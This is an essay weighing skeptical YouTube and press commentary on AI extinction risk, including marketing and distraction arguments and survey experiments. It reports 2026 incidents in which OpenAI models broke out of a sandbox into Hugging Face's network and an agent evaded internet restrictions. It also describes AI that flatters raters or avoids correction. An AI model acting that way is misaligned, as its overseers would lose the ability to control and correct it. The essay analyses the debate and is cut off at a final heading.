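# Skeptical and Debunking YouTube Commentary on AI Existential Risk

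## What the skeptical videos are and what they answer

Skeptical YouTube commentary on AI existential risk is a loose genre of videos whose makers doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will end humanity, or that the possibility deserves the attention it gets. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. Comedians, physicists, programmers and machine learning researchers make these videos, often as response videos that criticize or answer another video by name.

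One such exchange starts with Kurzgesagt's *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024), a seventeen-minute animation from a German science channel. "Intelligence is power, and we're the species that exploited it the most," the narrator says, according to subtitles on the language-learning site VoiceTube, and then turns to machines that might take that position from us. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the channel Internet of Bugs, criticizes the animation and four other videos in *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*. In the video's description, he calls the extinction theory "unsupported nonsense" and asks whether popular educational channels have become the public relations arm of the AI industry. He also links to news stories from late November 2025, so his answer came more than fifteen months after the animation.

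### The case for existential risk in four claims

Versions of the case differ in length and in confidence. The shortest fair form has four claims:

1. AI will become far more capable than people.
2. The goals of such an AI may not match ours.
3. People may be unable to correct it.
4. The loss that follows could be permanent.

The first claim has two stages. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI better than any human at practically every intellectual task. People who expect superintelligence reason that no known limit stops AI at the human level, that computers, unlike brains, can be made larger and faster, and that AI able to do AI research could speed up the development of its successors. A joint film by the animation channel Rational Animations and ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns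 on extinction risk, tells the story this way. The introduction to its script, *RA x ControlAI video*, describes a timeline from today's chatbots to systems "vastly smarter than all of humanity combined". The claim itself sets no date, so a person can hold it and still expect superintelligence to be fifty years away.

The second claim concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Alignment is difficult because developers do not write a system's goals by hand. A large language model, the basis of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network trained to predict text. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the output scores well. If the score rewards answers that human raters like, the procedure may produce a system that flatters raters, which is close to what the makers wanted but not the same.

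To correct such a system, its makers would have to notice the fault and then retrain it or switch it off. The third claim rests on the observation that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. A system that can plan and is pursuing the wrong goal would therefore tend to avoid correction, even without malice or consciousness. The fourth claim separates this risk from ordinary disasters. Engineers can study a plane crash and build safer aircraft, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

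The claims form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. If p₁ is the probability of the first claim, p₂ the probability of the second given that the first is true, and so on, the risk is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. Someone who gives each claim a probability of one half gets a risk of about 6 percent, while someone who gives each nine tenths gets about 66 percent. Modest disagreements about each claim can therefore produce very different totals, and a person can think the outcome unlikely and still find a 6 percent risk intolerable. Enthusiasts call the result "p(doom)", though it is a personal judgment rather than a measurement. In KQED's podcast episode *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, the sociologist Alex Hanna recalls Senator Chuck Schumer asking participants at a Senate forum in late 2023 for their p(doom), and calls it the wrong question.

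"AI doom" and "doomer" are informal and often hostile names for the view that the outcome is likely and for the people who hold it. Few of those people speak for the whole group. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports, without citing a survey, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. That counts against anyone who gives a date in the next few years, but it leaves the four claims largely unaffected, since none of them describes the danger as imminent.

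### What the skeptics attack

Many skeptics dispute the capability claim. *Calming the AI Doom Narrative*, a summary on the site Learning Library, describes a video whose maker argues that language models, even with OpenAI's then-new "agent mode", handle only short, well-defined tasks that a human starts, and show none of the independent strategy that a threat to humanity would require. Researchers measure how long a task a model can handle by its time horizon, the skilled human working time of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate. An argument about what current models can't do describes the models of a particular month and becomes dated as they do. In *A Modern Luddite Guidebook to AI Discourse*, chluebi, a self-described non-specialist, asks people who make this argument whether they mean that the current model is bad or that AI will always be bad, and only the second contradicts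 the capability claim.

Others accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the systems will improve, but dispute that this will make them dangerous. *AI Doomer Doublethink* (Internet of Bugs, 2026) responds to the argument that we cannot predict systems that we grow rather than build. Brown points out that nobody fully predicts road traffic or the workings of a search engine's index either, and neither has threatened human survival. He is right that unpredictability alone does not make a thing lethal. But traffic has no goals, and the second and third claims are about systems that do, so the comparison answers only part of the argument. Brown also addresses correction. The chapter list of his October video *No, AI Will Not Doom Us All* (Internet of Bugs, 2025) includes more than two minutes on "The Last-Ditch Off-Button".

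A motive argument casts doubt on a claim because of who gains from it. The comedian Adam Conover has made videos that treat AI doom as a sales pitch. On KQED's program, the linguist Emily Bender, Hanna's co-author, says that "it's so powerful, it's going to kill us all" is also a way of advertising power. Such an argument can lower the weight a listener gives to a company's testimony, but it cannot show that any of the four claims is false, and it depends on identifying the interests correctly. Hanna says in the same episode that the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which one ending is human extinction, works at OpenAI. But The Philadelphia Inquirer describes that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, as a former employee who has criticized the company's safety practices, and a critic who has left a company has rather different incentives from an employee.

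Another objection, about priorities, is that talk of extinction draws attention and political effort away from harms AI already causes, such as disinformation, faulty facial recognition, sexual deepfakes and harm to vulnerable chatbot users. Someone can hold this view and still agree that superintelligence would be dangerous. A related objection concerns the remedy. In the video script *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar warns that a body with the power to stop dangerous technology would sit outside democratic and judicial checks, and complains that podcast hosts never raise this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction. This worry about liberty would remain even if all four claims were true.

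### Why the attacks come apart

The same person often makes several of these attacks at once. Brown's essay, for example, argues that human-level AI is not close, that some of those who warn about it are "grifters", and that real victims are waiting while everyone argues. These arguments are largely independent. A reader could reject the one about motives and still accept his list of people whom AI has hurt. Brown himself asks whether ControlAI and similar groups mean to crowd out other problems, and answers, "I don't know, and I couldn't care less." He objects to the effect. He also doesn't claim that self-improving AI is impossible. He writes that it might exist decades from now, and that neither he nor anyone else knows.

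Hank Green, who hosts the science channel SciShow, writes in a statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer's article that he leans toward finding the idea that AI would kill us silly. He still thinks his viewers should hear the claim, and SciShow made an episode sponsored by ControlAI.

Some people who doubt that superintelligence will cause extinction still worry about AI. One of them, who is "generally dismissive" of doom stories, wrote *Slopworld 2035*, a story on the Effective Altruism Forum in which mediocre AI spreads through overconfidence and greed. It starts with the decline of a small architecture firm and ends in nuclear war, an outcome about as bad as those in doom stories but reached without superintelligence.

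Still, some skeptical positions contain a tension. As chluebi observes, "AI is empty hype" and "AI is scarily effective" start from opposed assumptions, and both supporters and opponents of AI switch arguments without changing their verdict on it. A skeptic can hold both views by specifying which abilities AI has and which it lacks. For example, a system may be excellent at faking a voice but hopeless at running a long project. Creators who say "it doesn't work" in one chapter of a video and "it is replacing everyone" in the next should explain that distinction to viewers.

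### Who makes the videos

Comedians and political essayists, including Conover, mostly argue about money and power. Science commentators more often dispute whether there is any intelligence to fear. The physicist Angela Collier, for example, made an hour-long video titled "AI does not exist but it will ruin everything anyway", a title that combines doubt about AI's capabilities with alarm about its harms. *Response to Dr. Collier on AI* (2023), by a blogger who works in the field, disputes some of her points.

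Programmers judge AI systems by the code they produce. One of them is Brown, whom Larson introduces in *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing* as a developer with more than 37 years' experience at Amazon, IBM, Sun Microsystems and various startups. Long experience in software is not quite the same as research on neural networks. Brown's channel, Internet of Bugs, had about 86,000 subscribers in early November 2025. Machine learning researchers appear mainly on interview channels such as Machine Learning Street Talk, where guests from both camps argue at length. Academic critics from neighboring fields overlap with all of these groups. Bender and Hanna, for example, host the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026), they respond to a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted.

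On the other side, general science channels such as Kurzgesagt and SciShow take up the subject now and then. The main channels that specialize in it are these:

- Robert Miles AI Safety explains technical alignment ideas to a general audience. When Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, asked people to name a safety YouTuber, nearly all named Miles first.
- Rational Animations makes animated films about AI safety and the long-term future, with about $4.4 million in grants by the channel's own count, as Abramovitch reports. AISafety.com lists it beside Miles under *Media channels*.
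- AI in Context, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes cinematic documentaries with a presenter.
- Species is Drew Spartz's channel, with more than 300,000 subscribers in April 2026. Spartz has lately turned from industry news to stories of how an AI takeover might go.
- Siliconversations makes AI safety videos and has received money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funds other creators, according to *What's going on in video in AI safety these days?*
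- Digital Engine and Inside AI are both the work of John Leaver, who appears on the same list.

### Three questions for judging a video

In describing his reply to the science channels, Brown says they present AI as an "inevitable" god-like force "destined to either save or destroy humanity". Kurzgesagt opens more cautiously, saying that we are about to create something that "may" end our unrivaled position. "About to" partly supports Brown on inevitability, but "may" is much weaker than "destined". The charge of inevitability fits the campaigners even less well. ControlAI wants governments to act, and other groups want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence. Neither demand would make sense if they thought nothing could stop it.

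A video's evidence may not bear on a premise of that claim. For his October 2025 video, Brown lists news stories about self-driving car accidents, chatbots posing as therapists and a man whom police jailed after a false facial recognition match. These are good evidence that AI does harm now, so they support his argument about priority, but they are not evidence against any of the four claims. If anything, a product that misbehaves against its maker's wishes slightly supports the second. A failed coding test does bear on the first claim, but only for the model tested and the date of the test.

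One test of a skeptical video is whether it addresses the standard replies, which safety creators have given so often that a serious skeptic can be expected to know them. When told that today's systems are weak, safety creators reply that their claim concerns later ones. Brown does try to address this by citing a leading researcher who doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, which is at least a reason to expect progress to slow. To the off-switch argument, they reply that a system able to plan would act before anyone reached for the switch, so a video that shows only that switches exist doesn't answer them. To the motive argument, they reply that a profitable claim can be true and that many who warn work outside the companies, although Kokotajlo himself, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's article, sees "a real risk" of safety advocates being too cozy with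 AI firms. To the complaint about priority, they reply that a society can work on two problems at once, so a skeptic has to show that one concern actually displaces the other. Brown offers interviews from early 2026 in which, he says, ControlAI's chief executive steered the conversation from sexual images generated by the chatbot Grok toward extinction. These interviews are the right kind of evidence, but there are only a few of them.

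## The claim that AI doom is marketing

In April 2023 the comedian Adam Conover published a 25-minute YouTube essay on the rush to sell AI. He argues that companies use "AI" as a marketing term that makes barely functional products sound advanced and raises the stock price. He exempts the research field of the same name, which he says has made major strides. Harrison Dupré's *Video Brutally Takes Down the AI Hype Wave* quotes his remarks on extinction. Conover dismisses people's worry that superintelligent AI is "right around the corner" as "a tech bro fantasy, designed to distract" them from what he considers the real danger, companies lying about what their broken tools can do.

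He supports the claim about products much better than the claim about fear. He gives examples of exaggerated products, including Tesla's Autopilot and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and explains that companies exaggerate because investors want a technology that will dominate an industry and aren't impressed by mere profit. Weak products are also some evidence that superintelligence was not imminent in April 2023. But "designed" implies that somebody produced the fear on purpose, and a chatbot's factual errors are no evidence of that.

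Conover later discussed the subject with specialists on *Factually!*, his interview show. In October 2024, he talked to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, about their book *AI Snake Oil*. The description of that episode, *Two Computer Scientists Debunk A.I. Hype with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*, is entirely about products, including "AI" that turns out to be low-paid people. The two returned on March 18, 2026, for *Debunking AI's "Existential Risk" with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*, a 77-minute episode about their essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

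"Debunking" is too strong a word for what the guests have said elsewhere. In a remark about extinction quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan argues that power belongs partly to an AI system and partly to the environment where people deploy it, and "that environment is something that we control". According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor compares AI to electricity or the internet, with effects that unfold over decades. Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion that policymakers should take the technology seriously, and that he disputes claims of a transformation within a year or two.

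This is a real argument against the claim that people may be unable to correct a powerful system. It depends on how well people control the places where AI runs. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment without internet access, and into the network of the AI company Hugging Face, as Schneier (2026) recounts in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. That is a bad sign for control, though one escape doesn't refute a thesis about decades. Narayanan's argument doesn't depend on why an executive talks about extinction, and it is stronger than the claim that doom is hype.

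Political shows have made related charges. The podcast Behind the Bastards, which also appears on YouTube, ran an episode on January 30, 2024, titled *Tech Bros Have Built A Cult Around AI*. Calling a group a cult differs somewhat from accusing it of marketing, because cult members believe what they preach. The Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook* makes the marketing charge under the heading "AI Panic Marketing", with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as its first example. The evidence it cites includes his remark that the bad case is "lights out for all of us".

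### Newport and "doom trolling"

Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University with a YouTube channel, gave the charge a new name in June 2026: "doom trolling". In a New York Times essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, he accuses AI companies of solemnly describing the harms their models will cause while acting helpless to prevent them. One chapter of a companion video urges viewers to use the term, according to the episode notes for Newport's *Dear AI Companies*.

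Newport was reacting to *When AI Builds Itself*, a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The report said that AI might soon design its own successors and that humans might lose control of them. It favored slowing down "if it were possible", but suggested that Anthropic would have to keep going while less cautious developers did. In his blog post *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy paper saying it fears its pickup trucks may burst into flames, but regrets that it can do nothing as long as "less cautious" carmakers exist.

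Newport's main argument is a dilemma. If the companies believe their warnings, he says, the only acceptable response is to stop work at once and lobby with everything they have to make the others stop. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a small number of stockholders. Newport calls their conduct monstrous in either case, so one can condemn the messaging without knowing what Altman believes.

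I would be too quick to accept his claim that "every reasonable ethical system" demands an immediate stop.

Someone who judges acts by their consequences could conclude that a careful company should stay in the race if its leaving would make extinction more likely. Newport answers that another actor's wrongdoing gives nobody the right to do the same. He points to the American biotech industry of the 1990s, which lobbied for limits on genetic engineering and did not rush to clone humans before China could. His reply works well against a company that only races but less well against one that also asks for limits, and he concedes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for regulation. Still, the race argument should be examined closely because it permits a company to do what it already wanted to do.

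Newport wants AI companies to talk instead like any other consumer business, explaining benefits and taking responsibility for harms. A reader commenting on his blog raised the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew that their business posed grave risks and hid it. If the danger from AI is real, a cheerful AI company would be doing the same. Newport's better proposal is that the government make its voluntary program for assessing models before release mandatory, which would test the claims of any company that boasts of destructive power.

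The dilemma does not settle whether AI is dangerous. Newport relies instead on his separate assurance, as a computer scientist, that companies can build very useful products on generative AI without advancing toward existential harm. That may well be true of the products, but it has little bearing on a company that is trying to automate AI research, which was the subject of Anthropic's report.

### From a motive to a conclusion

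Written out in full, the marketing argument goes like this:

1. AI executives warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe.
2. Such warnings make their products look powerful, or invite rules that shut out rivals.
3. So the executives give the warnings for gain.
4. So the danger is not real.

The opening premise is true of some executives and false of many. Two years after ChatGPT's release, The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, found that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly said AI could cause human extinction. But among the current heads of the largest technology companies, only Elon Musk had said so explicitly. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave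 oven, and the value of his company, Nvidia, rose 701 percent in those two years. A skeptic can reply that Nvidia profits from other people's hype without adding to it. Even so, most of the industry's richest companies evidently saw no need to market AI as an extinction risk.

Newport thinks the warnings sometimes pay. In *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?*, a video from May, Newport (2026) notes that Anthropic reached a trillion-dollar valuation after it presented its model Claude Mythos as a threat to cybersecurity everywhere. But he also argues that fear had become bad for business. He suspects that bankers preparing the companies' stock market listings disliked it, and a Quinnipiac survey in March found that most Americans now expected AI to do more harm than good. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April and released a version with guardrails in June. The Trump administration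 then put the models on an export-control list and forced the company to disable access for a time. Newport thinks the administration was partly objecting to a publicity stunt. Whatever officials intended, a company that promotes its model as dangerous may lead the government to treat it that way.

The other supposed benefit is regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. The investor David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear in this way to hold back upstart competitors, and the blogger at fromjason.xyz sees a strategy to kill open-source AI. Two episodes count against this theory. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which The Obsolete Newsletter calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. And according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which the newsletter cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to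 a meeting in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

More recent evidence fits a different version of the theory, in which companies seek light rules to prevent stricter ones. In October 2026, the blogger Zvi described in *AI #191* a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. He judged it similar to an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. That looks like a company protecting its interests, but it is less clear why such a company would first frighten legislators, who tend to want strong rules when they are afraid.

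Even if the warnings are profitable, it doesn't follow that executives give them for that reason, because people often profit from saying what they believe. One test is what they said before they had a product to sell. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". As the company neared profitability, he began to play extinction down. A commenter on the newsletter's essay reads the same history the other way, arguing that OpenAI started as a safety organization, so Altman could have used fear to raise money and dropped it once safety stood in the way of profit. The dates are consistent with both explanations. The journalist largely accepts that the commenter's is possible, but guesses that Altman meant what he wrote in 2015.

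Newport himself attributes the warnings more to Silicon Valley culture than to salesmanship. In the May video he calls the investment explanation only "partly true" and traces the warnings to online forums of the early 2000s, such as LessWrong, used by engineers who called themselves rationalists. Some of them studied existential risks by multiplying the probability of each disaster by the harm it would cause, a method he considers mathematically sound, and put superintelligent AI on their list beside asteroids and pandemics. OpenAI grew out of that circle, and Anthropic grew out of OpenAI. Newport concludes that their leaders "just kept talking the way that every single person they knew was talking". A month later, in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he lists prestige, recruiting and regulatory capture as possible motives and again ranks Silicon Valley culture above them.

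If he is right, the worry came before the companies and helped create them, which is one of the standard replies to the marketing argument. That doesn't show the worry is correct, since a close-knit community can talk itself into an error. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, in New Lines Magazine, draws roughly the right lesson, that the origin of these beliefs does not make them wrong but is a reason for skepticism.

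Another reply is that many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. The Obsolete Newsletter cites Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who stayed out of the big technology companies. Others gave up a financial stake. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Such people may have other incentives, such as attention or loyalty to a movement, but the marketing claim depends on commercial motives.

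The final step, from the motive to the conclusion that AI is safe, fails even if everything before it is true. Suppose a listener starts with a 10 percent probability that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. If an executive is twice as likely to warn of the danger when it is real as when it isn't, his warning should raise her odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. If he would give the same warning either way because it sells, her odds should stay at 1 to 9. Exposing the motive therefore returns her to 10 percent, not to zero. To go lower, she needs evidence about the technology, such as Narayanan's argument about control. Likewise, proof that Ford wrote the imaginary paper for publicity would not show whether the trucks burn.

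Careful skeptics answer that people can believe a warning and also use it commercially. The New Lines writer says that talk of doom keeps Musk in the press and improves his image as a futurist, but adds that he "might actually believe it, too". Schneier, a security expert, says that OpenAI turned the Hugging Face break-in into a "PR opportunity" but that "the implications are real". This version of the marketing charge is the most defensible. It gives listeners reason to distrust how a warning is presented and to look for independent evidence, but not to conclude that the danger is invented.

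### What the companies did in 2026

If the warnings were only advertising, one would expect companies to keep issuing them and to avoid any losses because of them. In 2026 some companies did begin to take losses over their warnings, so the year is a fair test of the claim, though the losses varied a good deal in size.

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman said had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company had also pledged in its published policies to pause development at a "critical" level of danger, and several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that its models appeared to have reached that level. So OpenAI was partly responding to a security failure, as any business might, and partly keeping a promise, perhaps late. Axios reported in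 August that one kind of training had stopped for two weeks, which is a modest setback.

Newport also saw marketing in the incident, but as the motive for the experiment rather than the warning. In a post of July 27, he denied that any agent had gone "rogue" and blamed OpenAI's sloppiness. After OpenAI released more details, he wrote in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* that the only real explanation for running such agents unsupervised was the "marketing juice" of a high place on a hacking leaderboard. A commenter objected that autonomous agents can do work that a human approving every step cannot, which gives a company a reason other than publicity to test them. Newport uses the commercial motive to explain a danger that he accepts as real. He calls the resulting system "unreliable and dangerous" and wants strict liability for the harm it does.

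A company gives up much less by endorsing a slowdown than by pausing. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Most signers did not want to stop. In Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the researcher Daniel Eth compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. In September Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within days, according to Search Engine Journal's *MIT, Anthropic & OpenAI Sent The Same Warning*.

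The companies' endorsements of a slowdown are weak evidence of their motives. A sincere company that feared losing ground to its rivals would ask for a collective slowdown while continuing to race, and so would a cynical one that expected the request to fail. There was reason to expect failure, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

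A September 14 headline over a post by Mark (2026), *AI doom warning is vague and non-specific, don't fall for it*, attributes to Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, the view that none of these companies were slowing down. That view had some support at the time, since OpenAI's summer pause had ended and its largest training run had restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI. *The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport* (2026), from Dreaming Against The Machine, discussed the "resurgent claims of AI doom" on September 22.

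By then, Newport had taken the companies' staff at their word. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These statements would be odd marketing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) called it stunning that employees would claim to be building what they believe is a weapon of mass destruction and have no interest in stopping. This criticism is the side of his dilemma that assumes the companies are sincere, and it is now the harder side for Anthropic to answer.

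The most expensive decisions came after these comments. On September 20 an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. On September 28 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Holding back a finished model means giving up revenue, and a failure to stay within authorized scope is a less flattering reason to do so than a model being too powerful to release.

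A skeptic can point out that Anthropic also withheld Mythos, then sold it two months later. The comparison will look apt if GPT-6.1 Astra reappears soon with minor changes. Fear of lawsuits would also explain the decision to withhold Astra, especially after the break-in at Hugging Face. But a company that withdraws a product because it failed a safety test is behaving much as Newport says Ford would, and it could do so without any view about human extinction.

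## The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

According to the distraction argument, even a company's sincere warnings about extinction could do harm if they leave less room for other subjects. Most replies to the charge that such warnings are marketing don't address this argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity.

Carl Brown's 2026 essay for Internet of Bugs has one of the fuller versions. To the familiar present harms, such as disinformation and sexual deepfakes, he adds "AI psychosis" (delusions that develop around chatbot use), effects on jobs, court cases that chatbots invent, and faulty recognition of license plates. He wants society to put preventing and repairing this damage ahead of any future AI that may never become a problem. His reasoning comes to this:

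1. AI in its current form is hurting people, and society could reduce the damage.
2. Attention to AI's dangers is limited.
3. People who warn of extinction turn conversations about present harms toward a hypothetical one.
4. So their warnings leave present victims with less help than they would otherwise get.

Few people on any side dispute the first premise, that AI already causes harm. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that Grok had made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident database entry with a machine-written summary, gives a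 total of about 3 million between December 29 and January 9, with 23,000 likely depicting minors.

The second premise is plainly true of a podcast episode or a committee hearing, because its time is limited. It is less obviously true of public attention to AI as a whole, which can grow.

For the third, Brown relies on interviews from early 2026 in which, he says, ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, changed the subject to extinction. News about Grok's images or security holes in AI agents had prompted the programs, but Brown doesn't name any of the programs. Miotti does talk about superintelligence in other interviews, but the hosts chose that subject. The Future of Life Institute's interview is titled *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, and McCormack introduces *Andrea Miotti* as a conversation about the race to build such systems. To check Brown's charge, one would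 need transcripts showing who raised Grok, how long Miotti discussed it and whether he came back to it.

### Relative privation

Brown calls the technique the "fallacy of relative privation", dismissing a problem by pointing to a worse one. He adds that the worse problem has no ready solution, so the listener gives up on the smaller one too. In his example, someone complains about billionaires and is told "Welcome to Late-Stage Capitalism", as though only a new economic system would help. Brown answers that enforcement of the Sherman Antitrust Act and the recovery from the Great Depression prove otherwise. By the same reasoning, legislators can ban undressing apps before anyone solves alignment.

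It is a fallacy to dismiss a present harm because a worse one is possible, but mentioning the worse problem isn't always a way of dismissing the smaller one. A campaigner commits the fallacy by saying that Grok's images hardly matter because superintelligence would kill everyone. But one who says that xAI failed to control an image generator, and that more capable systems will be harder to control, is using the images as evidence of the larger risk. Spending the next dollar on the larger problem isn't a fallacy either, provided the estimates of its size and probability are sound.

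Brown's charge of distraction depends, more than he acknowledges, on his view that the estimates are worthless. Warnings about extinction are a distraction only if the danger isn't real. So the argument is most convincing to people who already doubt the risk, and it gives others little reason to start doubting.

He rejects the superintelligence story but doesn't dismiss every future danger. He recommends the AI Red Lines Statement as a better guide, and the passage he quotes lists engineered pandemics and mass unemployment alongside disinformation and the manipulation of children.

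### Three versions and the evidence each needs

People who say "distraction" may mean that extinction talk draws the public's attention away from present harms. Researchers can test this by showing extinction stories to randomly chosen people and comparing their concern about present harms with that of people who didn't see the stories.

They may mean instead that extinction talk diverts money and regulation from present harms. Testing this would require grant records, staff numbers, hearing schedules and bills, and an estimate of what would have happened without that talk. Brown also describes a less direct effect, in which, he argues, fear of superintelligence lets Silicon Valley resist every limit by saying that China will otherwise get there first. Evidence for this would be lawmakers who dropped a rule about present harms and gave the race with China as their reason. Treasury Secretary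 Bessent made the race argument when he said "We can't pause," but he was opposing the slowdown that extinction campaigners wanted, not a rule about present harms.

Critics may instead mean that somebody diverts attention on purpose. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called the extinction narrative a diversion tactic by people heavily invested in AI companies. Benefiting from a diversion doesn't prove intent, so the accusation needs documents, testimony or a pattern of conduct that is hard to explain any other way. Brown doesn't need to prove intent, because he wants to hold the campaigners accountable for the result whatever they intended, but he has to show that extinction talk does distract from present harms.

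### What the experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) directly tests whether extinction talk draws public attention away from present harms. It reports three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

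In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In the June experiment, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12 points. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, enough for some to appear confirmed by chance, and after they corrected for this, the 0.12-point increase was no longer statistically significant.

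One result favored the skeptics. In May, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, barely above the usual cutoff of 0.05. When Hoes and Gilardi asked again in June, they found a rise of 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain. The June figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but hard to reconcile with one as large as May's. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points. The experiments also differed somewhat, since May's participants each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind and June's rated them all.

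In June, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought the immediate harms more likely, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, and that wording fits her data.

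The design does not fully test Brown's complaint that audiences hear about extinction instead of Grok, because the control group read no headlines. Comparing the extinction group with the group that read about immediate harms would come closer to testing it. Participants can also give every danger a ten, so rating one highly does not require rating another lower.

A later survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and had to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of six. Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero through the famous open letters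 on AI risk, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

This was a test of persuasion, so it can't show that one concern displaces another. But the extinction message persuaded people less than messages about jobs and children in a direct comparison, so it is unlikely to crowd those concerns out of the public mind. Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the Seismic Foundation, treat extinction as a serious risk in their paper. They advise campaigners to lead with everyday harms because concern about those could build demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Brown might dislike the use of chatbot victims to promote that cause, but it would bring them the attention he asks for.

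Newer work has not settled the matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, but the questions were only about existential risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, still calls the distraction claim contested. It weighs Hoes and Gilardi's result against an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. That argument is about institutions, so a survey of newspaper readers does not test it.

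### Legislatures and newsrooms

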